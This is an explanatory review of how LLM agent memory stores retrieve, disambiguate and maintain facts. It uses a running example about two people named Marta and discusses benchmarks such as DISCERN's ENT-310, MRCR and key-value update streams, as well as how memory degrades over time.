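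- If one remains and its value has never changed, it simply answers.

"Where does Marta live?" could refer to the user's sister or the accountant, so the system would ask which one the user meant. If the user asked "Where does my sister Marta live?", it would answer Porto and mention Lisbon. If the user asked where the accountant lives, it would answer Braga. It would decline to give the accountant's birthday because nobody has mentioned it.

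The rule works only if the search leaves the right candidates, so the software requires the model to look for similar names before answering a vague question and to search before declining to answer. With these steps, a question takes 7.6 seconds on average.

### Testing DISCERN's claims

Ahuja and colleagues tested the system on ENT-310, their own benchmark of 310 questions about the simulated conversations of ten salespeople. Of these, 210 have answers in the store. They include 71 questions where the system must not use a similar company's facts and 15 where it should notice an ambiguity and ask about it. The rest test stable facts and changed values. A panel of four language models graded the answers.

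The table compares DISCERN with four other systems: one that searches extracted facts and summaries, one that lets a model search repeatedly, HippoRAG2 (a newer version of HippoRAG), and plain dense retrieval. The last column weights the four question groups by size.

| System | Asks when ambiguous (15) | Avoids similar company's facts (71) | Average of the four groups | All 210 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
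| DISCERN | 80.0% | 81.7% | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| Facts and summaries | 40.0% | 87.3% | 80.6% | 90.0% |
| Repeated search | 33.3% | 90.1% | 78.8% | 89.0% |
| HippoRAG2 | 33.3% | 80.3% | 76.9% | 86.7% |
| Dense retrieval | 13.3% | 83.1% | 71.4% | 84.7% |

Ahuja and colleagues base their claim that DISCERN is more accurate on its average score across the four groups of questions. This average gives one ambiguous question as much weight as 5.6 questions about stable facts, which they justify by noting that nearly every system does well on stable facts. But if every question counts equally, two simpler systems do better than DISCERN.

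The lead therefore comes from 15 questions. DISCERN got the equivalent of 12 right (95% interval about 55% to 93%), and the best of the others got 6 (about 20% to 64%). DISCERN is probably better at asking, but with so few questions, the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the links between similar names produce this advantage. In a single run without the tool that looks up similar names, the score on ambiguous questions stayed at 93.3%. DISCERN's prompt tells the model to ask when several entities fit, and that instruction may account for much of the advantage. Giving the same instruction to a model that uses plain search would be a useful comparison.

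DISCERN did slightly worse than plain dense retrieval and clearly worse than repeated search on the 71 questions about similar companies, which are closest to the Marta problem. It got roughly 13 of them wrong, and not all of these errors can be from excessive caution, because it wrongly declined to answer only about six of all 210 answerable questions.

There is stronger evidence that DISCERN avoids answering when the store doesn't contain the answer. Another 100 questions had no answer in the store, such as questions about a company that merely resembled one the salesperson had discussed. DISCERN declined or asked for clarification on 91 of them, compared with 73 for HippoRAG2 and 62 for repeated search. BM25 did so on 86, but it also refused 16% of the questions it could have answered, while DISCERN refused 3%.

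Since Ahuja and colleagues designed both the system and the benchmark, the benchmark may favour the abilities they had in mind. They had people check every question. They also ran an unadjusted DISCERN on LoCoMo, where it averaged 66.3% against 63.8% for HippoRAG2. But they did not use LoCoMo to test confusion between similar entities, so their results on that problem still lack outside confirmation.

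### Merge when saving, or decide when asked?

Merging helps when two names do refer to one thing. If a store keeps "Marta", "my sister" and "Marta S." as three people, a search that follows only one of them will miss facts stored under the other two. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) cleaned up graphs that language models had built from documents, where one concept might appear as "LLM", "LLMs" and "Large Language Models". By merging duplicates and removing doubtful relations, they cut about 40% of the entities and relations and improved the answers of four retrieval systems. Merging duplicates often worked better than keeping them and linking them as synonyms.

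That result seems to conflict with DISCERN's rule against merging, but the two systems face different errors. In graphs built from documents, the main problem is that the same thing appears under different names, whereas a user's contacts may include many people who share a name. As with slots, a false merge is harder to repair than a missed one, because the system may be unable to separate the two people's facts again unless it kept the original messages.

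Some systems combine the approaches. *H-Mem* (2026) merges entities whose names match closely enough. For short names and nicknames that remain separate, it can add a link that helps the search without treating them as the same person. *ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has a language model provisionally group mentions as each conversation arrives. After the last conversation, a model rereads the original dialogue and can split groups that mixed two people or merge groups that belong together.

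For an assistant's contacts, it seems safest to merge records automatically only on strong evidence, such as a shared email address or a statement from the user, and to link doubtful matches without merging them. But reliable identifiers are not always available. In Amin's data, people and companies that file reports have official numbers, but the subsidiaries they list do not. Name matching connected only 246 of 200,869 subsidiaries to a company with a number.

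### Ask the user, or guess?

Language models rarely ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. But when asked only to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved passages made the models ask less. An agent that retrieves "Marta Alves lives in Braga" may therefore be less likely to ask which Marta the user means than one that retrieves nothing.

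Telling a model to ask clarifying questions also has a drawback. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, had GPT-5.4 answer ambiguous questions from a simulated user who corrected wrong assumptions. The table shows averages per conversation.

| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Turns | Repeated questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 1.90 | 0.12 | 63.5% |
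| Ask if the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 4.20 | 1.83 | 59.8% |
| Detailed rules for when to ask | 0.68 | 2.10 | 0.15 | 64.7% |

The instruction to ask prevented most wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of the conversation, and the model often repeated questions. Dutta and colleagues wrote the detailed rules after reviewing such mistakes. These rules produced the largest share (39.5%) of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

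Whether the assistant asks the user should depend on how likely a guess is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do. With a probability of 0.61 for the sister, a guess would be wrong 39% of the time, so asking is worthwhile if a wrong answer would do more than about 2.6 times (1/0.39) as much harm as interrupting the user. Naming the wrong city in casual conversation may not be that harmful, but sending a parcel to Braga by mistake would be. This calculation treats 0.61 as a true probability, which it may not be because the formula's weights are fixed. For a simple question, the assistant can also give both answers: "Your sister lives in Porto, and Marta Alves lives in Braga."

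Sometimes the store has no answer about the right person, and the agent should decline to answer. Deng and Sinchaisri asked 60 such questions, and every search without a check for missing answers returned another person's value of the requested type. Choosing the right person among those with the same name didn't solve this. Checking that the retrieved fact gave the requested property of the right person caught all 60, but this check relied on the archive's fixed list of six slots. A check based only on scores and shared words didn't need the list, but it caught none of the 60. On LoCoMo, this second check caught 95% of unanswerable questions but also rejected 74% of answerable ones.

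In Marta's case, the store has the answer, and the user can resolve the ambiguity by saying "my sister". The system then drops the entry about Marta Alves. BM25 would still rank the hiking entry first, but dense retrieval now ranks the Porto entry first, so a search with k = 1 returns it.

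## How models choose among competing entries in the prompt

Retrieving the target entry doesn't guarantee a correct answer if the search also returns competing entries. Without any of the repairs described so far, a search with k = 5 returns three entries for Lisbon, one for Braga and one for Porto, and the answering model has to choose among them.

### How entries share attention

A language model reads its prompt through attention, an operation in which each word collects information from the words before it. The model gives the current word a query vector q and each earlier word a key vector kᵢ, and scores every match as sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d, where d is the number of dimensions. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

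wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

The weights always add up to 1, so one passage can gain attention only if others lose it.

Suppose each memory entry counts as a single word, and the Porto entry scores 2 while the other four score 1. Porto's weight is e² / (e² + 4e) = 0.40, the largest of any entry, but the three Lisbon entries together get 0.45. Merging the Lisbon entries into one would raise Porto to 0.58 and lower Lisbon to 0.21. A better match that raised Porto's score to 6 would help even more, giving it a weight of 0.97 with all four competitors still in the prompt.

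A real model repeats this calculation many times in each of its layers, so no single weight is the probability of an answer. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) nevertheless uses the formula to explain interference. If n values share the same key, each gets about 1/n of the attention, and Xie concludes that the model finds the newest one about 1/n of the time. With three values, accuracy would be 33%, but the 39 models in a test described below averaged 94%, so models must also use other information, such as the order of the values.

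### How many entries to return

Raising k makes the target more likely to reach the prompt but also adds competitors. In the earlier example, each of 200 independent entries outscores the target with probability 0.02. Assume that all the other entries in the prompt compete with the target, that the target gets w times as much attention as each of them, and that the model picks the target with probability w / (w + k − 1).

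| k | Target in the prompt | Right answer if w = 20 | Right answer if w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.95 |

The model that separates entries poorly is most accurate with 8 entries and loses more than half that accuracy by 50. The other is most accurate with 12 and loses little when given more. The best number of entries to retrieve, k, therefore depends on the answering model as well as on the search, and a developer who changes either should test k again.

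Shortening a prompt is safe only if the answer stays in it. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) showed this with BABILong, a benchmark that hides a few simple facts in passages from books. Arjmandi cut each prompt to a quarter of its length in two ways, by deleting the middle and by deleting only the surrounding book text.

| Model | Accuracy with the full prompt | Change after deleting the middle | Change after deleting only book text |
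|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | −14 points | +8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | −18 points | +10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | −43 points | +1 point |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | −61 points | +2 points |

Deleting the middle left all the facts intact in fewer than 1% of prompts. Lowering k can also remove the target when the search often ranks it low. Removing only the book text helped the two weaker models and made almost no difference to the stronger two. Opus, one of the stronger two, still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, so it had room to improve, contrary to what Arjmandi suggests, and most of its errors must have had a cause other than the book text. The book text didn't compete with the facts, so this test can't show how similar entries affect the models.

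### A stream of changing values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested competition directly. They gave models long streams of updates to 46 categories, mixed at random, such as "visual art: Braque" and, some lines later, "visual art: Pollock". The model then had to give the last value of every category. The test involved no search, and both the instructions and the question named the categories.

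As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, each doubling lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. At 400 updates, the largest models still had fairly high accuracy, while all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the right category. They tended to come from just before the last value when there were few updates, and from much further back when there were more.

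More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a second test with a stream of fixed length. They varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report, and accuracy again fell with the logarithm of that number. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, was right almost every time when asked for two categories and less than 5% of the time when asked for all 46.

This shows that length alone doesn't explain the errors. But the number of old values also stayed the same, so the test measures the difficulty of answering many questions at once and doesn't isolate the effect of old values. For an agent that asks only where Marta lives, the result is encouraging, because Maverick could find two current values in a stream with at least 125 values per category.

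Telling the model to forget earlier values, or to concentrate on what followed, hardly helped, changing accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates. The instruction to forget also shifted errors towards the values just before it, which models often returned. Asking the model to reason step by step generally didn't help either.

Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user had already asked for the current values and the assistant had answered, so that the remaining updates looked like a new task. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. The reset makes the model give less weight to everything before it, including facts that are still true, so it would suit a memory store only if the software placed all the current facts after it.

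### First values and latest values

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used similar streams to compare the two directions of interference. They gave 39 models 46 categories with up to 300 values each, and used the same streams whether they asked for the first value of each category or the latest.

With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% accuracy both when asked for the first value and when asked for the latest. Accuracy on first values was still 96% at 50 values per category, then fell to 73% at 100, 46% at 200 and 24.6% at 300. Accuracy on latest values was down to 3% at 300. Every model did worse overall on latest values than on first values, the reverse of the usual result with people.

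The types of error also differed. When asked for the first value, models most often gave none (51% of errors), but when asked for the latest, they most often gave another value from the right category (56%). Invented values made up less than 1% of errors in both cases, whereas Wang and Sun saw models invent more and more values at high loads. Models gave no sign of uncertainty in over 97% of their wrong answers.

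Chattaraj and Raj attribute the weakness on latest values to the transformer architecture, the type of neural network behind all 39 models. A word in a transformer can't attend to words that come after it, so early values are visible to more of the prompt than late ones, which may give them a lasting advantage. They also report that larger models were better at recalling first values but not latest ones.

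The paper's results count against this explanation. The paper scores each model by the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale, so a perfect model scores about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values. The gap between the two scores averaged 17 points for the seven Claude models and 69.5 for all 39 models. If the architecture alone caused the gap, one developer's transformers should not have a gap so far below the average, so training probably matters a great deal. The finding about size is also weak, because the sizes of proprietary models are guesses. For example, the paper lists GPT-5 nano with the same 2.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5.

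Some of the summary scores look wrong. GPT-5's score on first values is given as 186.4, but its accuracy at 300 values was 38%. Even with perfect accuracy at every lower load, its score could only have been about 182.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was perfect on first values at 300 but scored 22.0 on latest values. A model would get exactly that score if it were always right with three values and always wrong with 10 or more. A collapse that sudden could be a technical failure, such as running out of room for the answer. In 42.5% of the errors on latest values, models gave no value. Wang and Sun stopped testing reasoning models at around 100 updates because the models' reasoning used up the space for output.

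Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that they haven't looked inside the models to confirm the mechanism. Their results do show that many models in use in 2025 lost track of the latest value under heavy loads. But 300 values for each of 46 categories makes 13,800 entries, far more than the 3 to 20 that a memory search usually returns.

### Eight identical requests

AI laboratories measure a similar ability with MRCR, short for "multi-round coreference resolution". The prompt is a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as asking for a poem about Porto, and gets a different response each time. The model must then reproduce one of the responses, such as the third. The hardest common version has eight identical requests, so seven responses compete with the right one. The official score measures how closely the model's text matches the original.

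Models released in late 2025 and early 2026 did well on short conversations and much worse on long ones. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on the eight-request version. GPT-5.2 averaged 88 on conversations of up to 128,000 tokens, but 47 when the average included conversations of up to a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 85 to 50.

The newest scores are much higher. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported MRCR scores for that model of 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The announcement lists no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models, and its scores aren't directly comparable with those in *ATLAS*, which counted only exact matches.

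The strongest models can therefore now pick one of eight similar texts out of a very long prompt. The older view that any model loses track of similar passages as the prompt grows no longer holds, at least for eight competing texts. This result doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra would do with 300 values per category, because eight is far fewer. But MRCR is the closer comparison for a memory store that returns 20 entries.

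MRCR is easier than the agent's task in one respect, because the question gives the position of the right poem and the conversation preserves the order. But search results usually arrive in order of score, so the position of the Porto entry doesn't indicate its age. The model may also have to work out that one fact has made another out of date, as in the *STALE* tests, and MRCR doesn't measure that ability.

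### Near misses

A competing entry can also be a passage that almost meets the search criterion. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models about 26,000 random strings of letters and asked them to find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. They also added eight decoys, each a run of five strings in alphabetical order except for one swapped neighbouring pair. The table gives accuracy when the models were set to reason at length.

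| Model | No decoys | Eight scattered decoys | Eight decoys next to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% | 64% |

The same eight decoys ruined accuracy when scattered but did no harm when placed next to the target. Jain and Velingker think a cluster of nearly sorted words stands out, so the model can locate it directly and compare the candidates.

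The collapse doesn't occur under all conditions. Most failures occurred because the model reached its limit of 16,000 output tokens while still checking candidates, and a higher limit improved GPT-5.4's results. When the words came from real documents, scattered decoys lowered Opus's score from 61% to 49% but didn't hurt GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Clustered decoys raised all three models' scores well above those without decoys, probably because they showed the models where to look.

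The effect of grouping is encouraging for agents because a memory search already gathers the likely candidates into a short list, which resembles the clustered condition much more than the scattered one. Pasting a user's whole history into the prompt would leave "Marta lives in Lisbon" and "Marta moved to Porto in May" thousands of words apart. If a prompt contains many entries, putting those about the same person and property next to each other should make them easier to compare, although Jain and Velingker didn't test this with facts about people.

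### Dates, labels and order

The cheapest way to help the model choose is to show when the system learned each fact:

- 3 March: Marta lives in Lisbon
- 2 June: Marta moved to Porto in May

Dates add only a few words per entry, so there is little reason to leave them out. But developers using small models shouldn't rely on them, because the small models tested by Deng and Sinchaisri and by Poikarayil and colleagues made many mistakes even when the prompt showed which entry was newest.

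A label for the source can help when a date can't. "Marta Alves, the accountant" and "the user's sister Marta" show whom each entry is about, and "from an imported email" indicates that a fact may be older than the day it was saved. The memory software should write these labels itself, because the wording of a false entry can make it look authoritative, as in Ding and colleagues' tests.

Sorting the entries from oldest to newest, and telling the model about the order, would make a memory prompt more like the streams in the key-value tests. With three values per category, the 39 models picked the latest one about 94% of the time, even with 46 categories to handle at once. Sorting can't fix an overloaded prompt, because those streams were already in chronological order when accuracy collapsed. It also doesn't help the model tell similar entities apart. If the latest entry is about the accountant,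 a model that just uses the last line will answer "Braga".

### Removing competitors, or teaching the model to ignore them

Removing outdated entries before the model reads them is the best-supported method. In Deng and Sinchaisri's test, it helped far more than telling the model to use the latest date. It also makes a larger k safer, because the extra places go to current facts. But if the wrong entry is removed, the model can't correct the mistake, whereas a strong model might choose correctly if it saw both values with their dates. For such a model, it may be better to remove only clearly outdated values and leave doubtful ones in the prompt with labels.

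Xie proposes changing the model itself with SleepGate, a system that periodically reviews the key and value vectors the model has kept from its prompt. The design is inspired by the way sleep may help the brain weaken unneeded memories. One part marks an item as replaced when a later item seems to concern the same thing. A small trained network then gives each item a retention score r between 0 and 1, and the system adds 5 × ln r to the item's attention score before the softmax. This adds nothing when r = 1 and about −23 when r = 0.01, which divides the item's weight by ten billion before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

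Xie tested SleepGate on a tiny model with 793,000 parameters, trained from scratch on artificial updates. SleepGate found the latest of 5 values 99.5% of the time and the latest of 10 values 97% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 73.5% with 15 values and 16.5% with 30. None of the five other methods exceeded 18% accuracy.

The comparison is weak because the same model without SleepGate had barely learned to look up a value. It was right only 8% of the time even when there was a single value and nothing to interfere with it. SleepGate reached 82.5% in that condition, so much of its advantage must come from something other than suppressing old values, perhaps its different training.

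Xie's suggestion that the decline at 30 values may come from the small weights of 29 old values adding up and overwhelming the current value's weight is also doubtful. If each old value had r = 0.01, all 29 together would have less than a hundred-millionth of the current value's weight, assuming equal scores before the adjustment. More likely, the gate failed to mark many of the old values as outdated. This fits better with Xie's other explanation, that the vectors used to detect replacements are too small to handle so many similar items.

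SleepGate therefore has to recognise when a new statement replaces an earlier one, just as a memory store that retires old values does. A larger model trained this way might do it well, but Xie hasn't tested one, and most developers can't change the attention of a model that they use through another company's service. They can control what goes into the prompt, though, so they can keep the model from attending to an entry by leaving it out.

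## Managing a memory store that keeps growing

Keeping the wrong entries out of the prompt gets harder as an agent keeps writing to its store. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 sessions of conversation and asked the same questions at ten checkpoints. One of the ten memory systems they tested searched the unaltered conversations. Its accuracy on facts that never changed fell by 29 to 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50, depending on the model, even though every fact was still in the store. Similar entries from later sessions, such as other people's values for the same property, had displaced the correct entries in the search results. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave another person's value.

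Zhu and colleagues deliberately added the competing memories, so the size of the drop reflects their experimental design more than ordinary use. Agents that save their own work can also get worse in other ways.

### Copying past solutions

Some agents store solved tasks instead of facts. For each new task, the agent retrieves the most similar old ones and uses them as examples. If a stored solution was wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake and save it as another example. A correct solution can also mislead the agent if the new task is only superficially similar to the old one. As the agent saves more of its own output, the stored examples may become more alike, which would make it harder to tell suitable ones from unsuitable ones.

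Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three such agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. One answers questions about hospital records by writing code, one predicts the path of a car, and one classifies attacks on a network. Each started with 100 or 180 examples and worked through at least 1,200 tasks. The table shows their success rates.

| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
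|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, and the third did almost the same either way. The strictest filter worked best, but it used the correct answers, which an agent in real use doesn't have.

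Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. The more a task resembled the retrieved examples, the more the agent's output resembled the stored outputs. They measured both similarities as running averages, which can rise together simply because the store is growing, so the correlation alone is weak evidence. In a more direct test, they kept the driving agent's retrieved examples but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. When the agent saved every attempt, it fell further behind this error-free version as the run went on.

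With the strict filter, success was high when similarity was high. Similarity to past cases can therefore help or harm, depending on what the agent copies. But in a 2026 version of the study, Xiong and colleagues point out that even solutions that seem correct can be useless or misleading as examples.

### Lessons that an agent keeps rewriting

Other agents turn their experience into general lessons and revise them after each task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) found that such memories often help at first and then get worse. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent scored 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples but 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. In some tests, it scored lower than it did without memory. All the lessons were in the prompt, so the decline can't be due to some lessons crowding out others during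 a search.

Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. After ten rounds of updating its lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, it solved only 10 of them. Part of that drop is probably due to testing only puzzles the model had already solved, since it might fail some of them on a second attempt even without memory. Zhang and colleagues also ran a wider set of 33 puzzles ten times. Accuracy averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. This loss of 20 points is smaller than the first drop but far larger than the variation between runs, which was about 5 points.

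Stronger models' scores also fell from their peaks when a coding agent managed its own memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 28% without memory, rose to 40% with it, and fell to 18% after 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above its 40% without memory. Each score covers only 50 puzzles, and the highest of several noisy scores usually exceeds the last one even if performance hasn't changed. The declines of 12 points for GPT-5.5 and 10 for Claude are therefore weaker evidence than DeepSeek's decline of 22.

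To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. Without any memory it scored 38.6%.

| How the memory changed | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewriting lessons allowed | 43.2% |
| Adding only | 50.0% |
| Adding and deleting, no rewriting | 64.0% |
| Adding only, without seeing earlier lessons | 70.0% |
| Keeping the raw solutions | 76.6% |

Forbidding rewriting gained 6.8 points, allowing deletion gained another 14, and hiding the earlier lessons gained 20. These figures suggest that rewriting is not the most damaging single step, although Zhang and colleagues say it is. The three middle figures appear to come from single runs, and hiding the earlier lessons did not help when the agent updated its memory after every eight puzzles. The advantage of raw solutions over rewritten lessons is clearer.

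The models made three kinds of error in the lessons themselves: they combined experiences that did not belong together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted lessons too closely to the examples they had seen. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered performance by less than 4 points, so prompt length was not the main problem.

### Does growing similarity give a warning?

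If such declines happened because entries grew more alike, similarity should rise before accuracy falls. In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) looked for this pattern in 805 memory snapshots from 154 runs with 13 memory methods, all released by Zhang and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues attribute the similarity explanation to Zhang and colleagues, who actually attribute the declines to faulty updating.

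The researchers chose 14 statistics before looking at the accuracy curves. The main one was semantic density, the average similarity between all pairs of entries. An algorithm found where accuracy first turned downward and where each statistic first turned for the worse. If a statistic turned at task 100 and accuracy turned at task 150, the statistic's lead was 50 tasks.

Semantic density had a median lead of zero tasks over accuracy. The best candidate was the average distance from each entry to its nearest neighbour, a measure of local crowding, which turned a median of 50 tasks before accuracy did. But because so many statistics were tested, a result this strong could easily arise by chance (p = 0.0053 before correction for multiple tests and 0.105 after).

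These tests had little statistical power. Both turns were detectable in at most 18 runs for any statistic, and in only seven for semantic density. The study therefore can't rule out that similarity rises before accuracy falls.

A second analysis used the checkpoint after peak accuracy as its reference point, which allowed more comparisons.

| Statistic | Runs compared | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
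| Distance to nearest neighbour | 51 | 50 tasks |
| Similarity of the closest 1% of pairs | 25 | 75 tasks |
| Semantic density | 16 | 0 tasks |
| Number of entries | 49 | 50 tasks |
| Number of tokens | 54 | 50 tasks |

Local crowding now gave an early signal, but so did counting the entries. The signal also has two weaknesses. Almost any run has a peak, even if accuracy never really declines afterwards, and 45 of the 51 runs for nearest-neighbour distance came from two of the six test settings. Gupta and colleagues used the statistics to predict whether accuracy would soon fall below the level without memory. On methods left out of training, the similarity measures did no better than the number of entries. Their scores were 0.650 and 0.663, where chance gives 0.5.

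Gupta and colleagues then ran agents through 5,000 crafting tasks in a simulated world, testing them every 250 tasks. Performance collapsed only under the policy that put its entire, ever-growing store into the prompt, not under those that limited the store's size. GPT-5.4 mini accepts at most 272,000 tokens. The memory took up 258,952 tokens at the last checkpoint where the agent had any success and 291,064 at the next, where it had none. A straight line through the token counts at the first two checkpoints would have predicted the failure to within about 50 tasks.

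This collapse was small in absolute terms, because the agent had been solving only 2 to 4 of the 50 test tasks beforehand. The warning system trained on the snapshots raised false alarms in 57% of its decisions about the size-limited stores and detected the collapse in 18%. The missed detections provide little evidence about similarity, because an overfull prompt caused the collapse.

The study also ran each policy with only one order of tasks, so it may have missed a gradual decline. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether crowding around particular questions can predict failures when the prompt isn't full. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that it might, since accuracy on specific questions fell when they added competitors for those questions.

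### A few harmful entries

A store-wide average would also hide the problem if a few entries caused most of the interference. *When Memories Collide*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, reports this pattern in agents whose tasks move from one subject to another. Its system, AIM, records how much interference each entry causes and limits the entries that cause the most. It also uses sparse encoding, which imitates pattern separation in the brain. Sparse encoding substantially reduced interference in the first experiments, but in a follow-up with another model, most of the reduction came from the record of harmful entries.

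Zhang and colleagues found that one stored workflow in WebShop led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and that deleting only that workflow raised the success rate. Finding such entries may therefore be more useful than shrinking the whole store.

### Measuring what upkeep removes

Every upkeep policy risks removing something the agent will need. Zhu and colleagues measure that loss by asking each question under three conditions. The agent answers first normally, then with a perfect search of its store, and finally with the relevant passages from the original conversations. If the agent scored 60%, 75% and 95% respectively, search would account for 15 points of error, saving and upkeep for 20, and the answering model for the remaining 5.

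*Is One Score Enough?* (2026) adds a check that repeats old tasks at later checkpoints, since an overall score can rise while the agent forgets what it learned in its first week.

### Size caps

A cap deletes an entry whenever the store exceeds a fixed size. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tested caps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A capped store with half as many entries as an unlimited one matched its 97.5 successes per 100 tasks. In a run of 200 tasks, a capped store with a quarter as many entries matched the unlimited store's 192 successes. The choice of which entries to delete hardly mattered, and deleting the oldest did about as well as a learned policy.

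ALFWorld has only six types of task, so almost any 50 entries will include a useful example, but in a personal store a single entry may hold the only copy of a fact. If a cap deletes half the entries at random, the Porto entry survives with probability 0.5, while at least one of the three Lisbon entries survives with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Deleting the oldest entries first would favour the Porto entry but could remove Marta's birthday.

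A developer can check for lost memories by repeatedly asking about facts the user mentioned only once, with the questions grouped by the age and subject of the facts. *Is One Score Enough?* suggests balancing the store's space between subjects, so that memories about a subject the user discusses daily can't push out memories about a rare one.

### Expiry by age or disuse

Systems commonly let memories fade with age or delete those below an importance threshold, according to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026). Xiong and colleagues tested deleting records that the agent had rarely retrieved in a recent period. With the strict filter, this reduced the hospital agent's store from 1,012 records to 302 and left accuracy at 39%. The network agent's store shrank from 860 records to 148, and its performance fell by 1.5 points.

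Deleting entries because they go unused is risky when entries interfere with each other. With k = 3, the search never returns the Porto entry when the user asks where Marta lives, so the entry would look unused and be permanently lost because of a ranking error. The Lisbon entries would survive because the search keeps returning them.

Strict expiry by age avoids that problem but deletes old facts that are still true, including those needed only once a year. Moving expired entries to an archive before deleting them remedies both problems. If the archive often contains a better answer than the active store, the policy is removing too much.

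### Scoring entries by results

An agent can also judge entries by what happens after it retrieves them. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes keeping two counts for each entry, s for successes and f for failures. Its score is

s / (s + f).

After each task, the k retrieved entries share one point of credit or blame, so with equal shares each gets 1/k.

Suppose the Lisbon entries have been retired, and a search with k = 3 returns Porto, Braga and the hiking entry. The model answers "Porto" and the user confirms it. If the Porto entry started with s = 2 and f = 1, its score rises from 0.67 to 2.33/3.33 = 0.70. If the answer had been wrong, the score would have fallen to 2/3.33 = 0.60.

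The hiking entry gets the same credit. If this was its first retrieval, its score is now 0.33/0.33 = 1, although it contributed nothing. Waiting for more evidence doesn't help if the two entries always appear together, because the useless one gets credit every time. In one of Simsek's simulations, two entries with true values of 0.90 and 0.05 both ended with scores of 0.49 when the system always retrieved them together. The scores began to separate only when the useful entry appeared alone in about 30% of tasks.

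The method did detect outdated facts. In another of Simsek's tests, an entry about Czechoslovakia scored about 0.97 while it was correct. After the tasks changed so that the entry was wrong, its score fell below 0.40 within about 200 tasks and eventually reached 0.17. But a useless entry about Python lists scored 0.77, the same as the useful entry it resembled.

Outcome scoring may wrongly delete entries that the agent needs only for hard tasks, because the agent often fails those tasks. In a simulation of this problem, scores were negatively correlated with the entries' true value (−0.33). Scoring entries separately for each type of task would help reveal the error. If an entry gains credit from other entries retrieved with it, a developer can randomly leave it out of some searches and compare the success rates with and without it.

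The method also needs reliable reports of success. When Xiong and colleagues deleted records with poor results, using the correct answers to judge success, the network agent improved from 63.3% to 67.7%. With a language model as judge, the same policy lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1%. An assistant that treats silence as approval would have the same problem. If a user didn't notice the answer "Lisbon", the assistant would count it as a success for the Lisbon entry.

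### Periodic consolidation

Consolidation replaces many entries with fewer, more general ones. It can remove outdated values, but it may also remove exact details and exceptions. If Marta lives in Porto only on weekdays, a summary may keep "Marta lives in Porto" and drop "only on weekdays".

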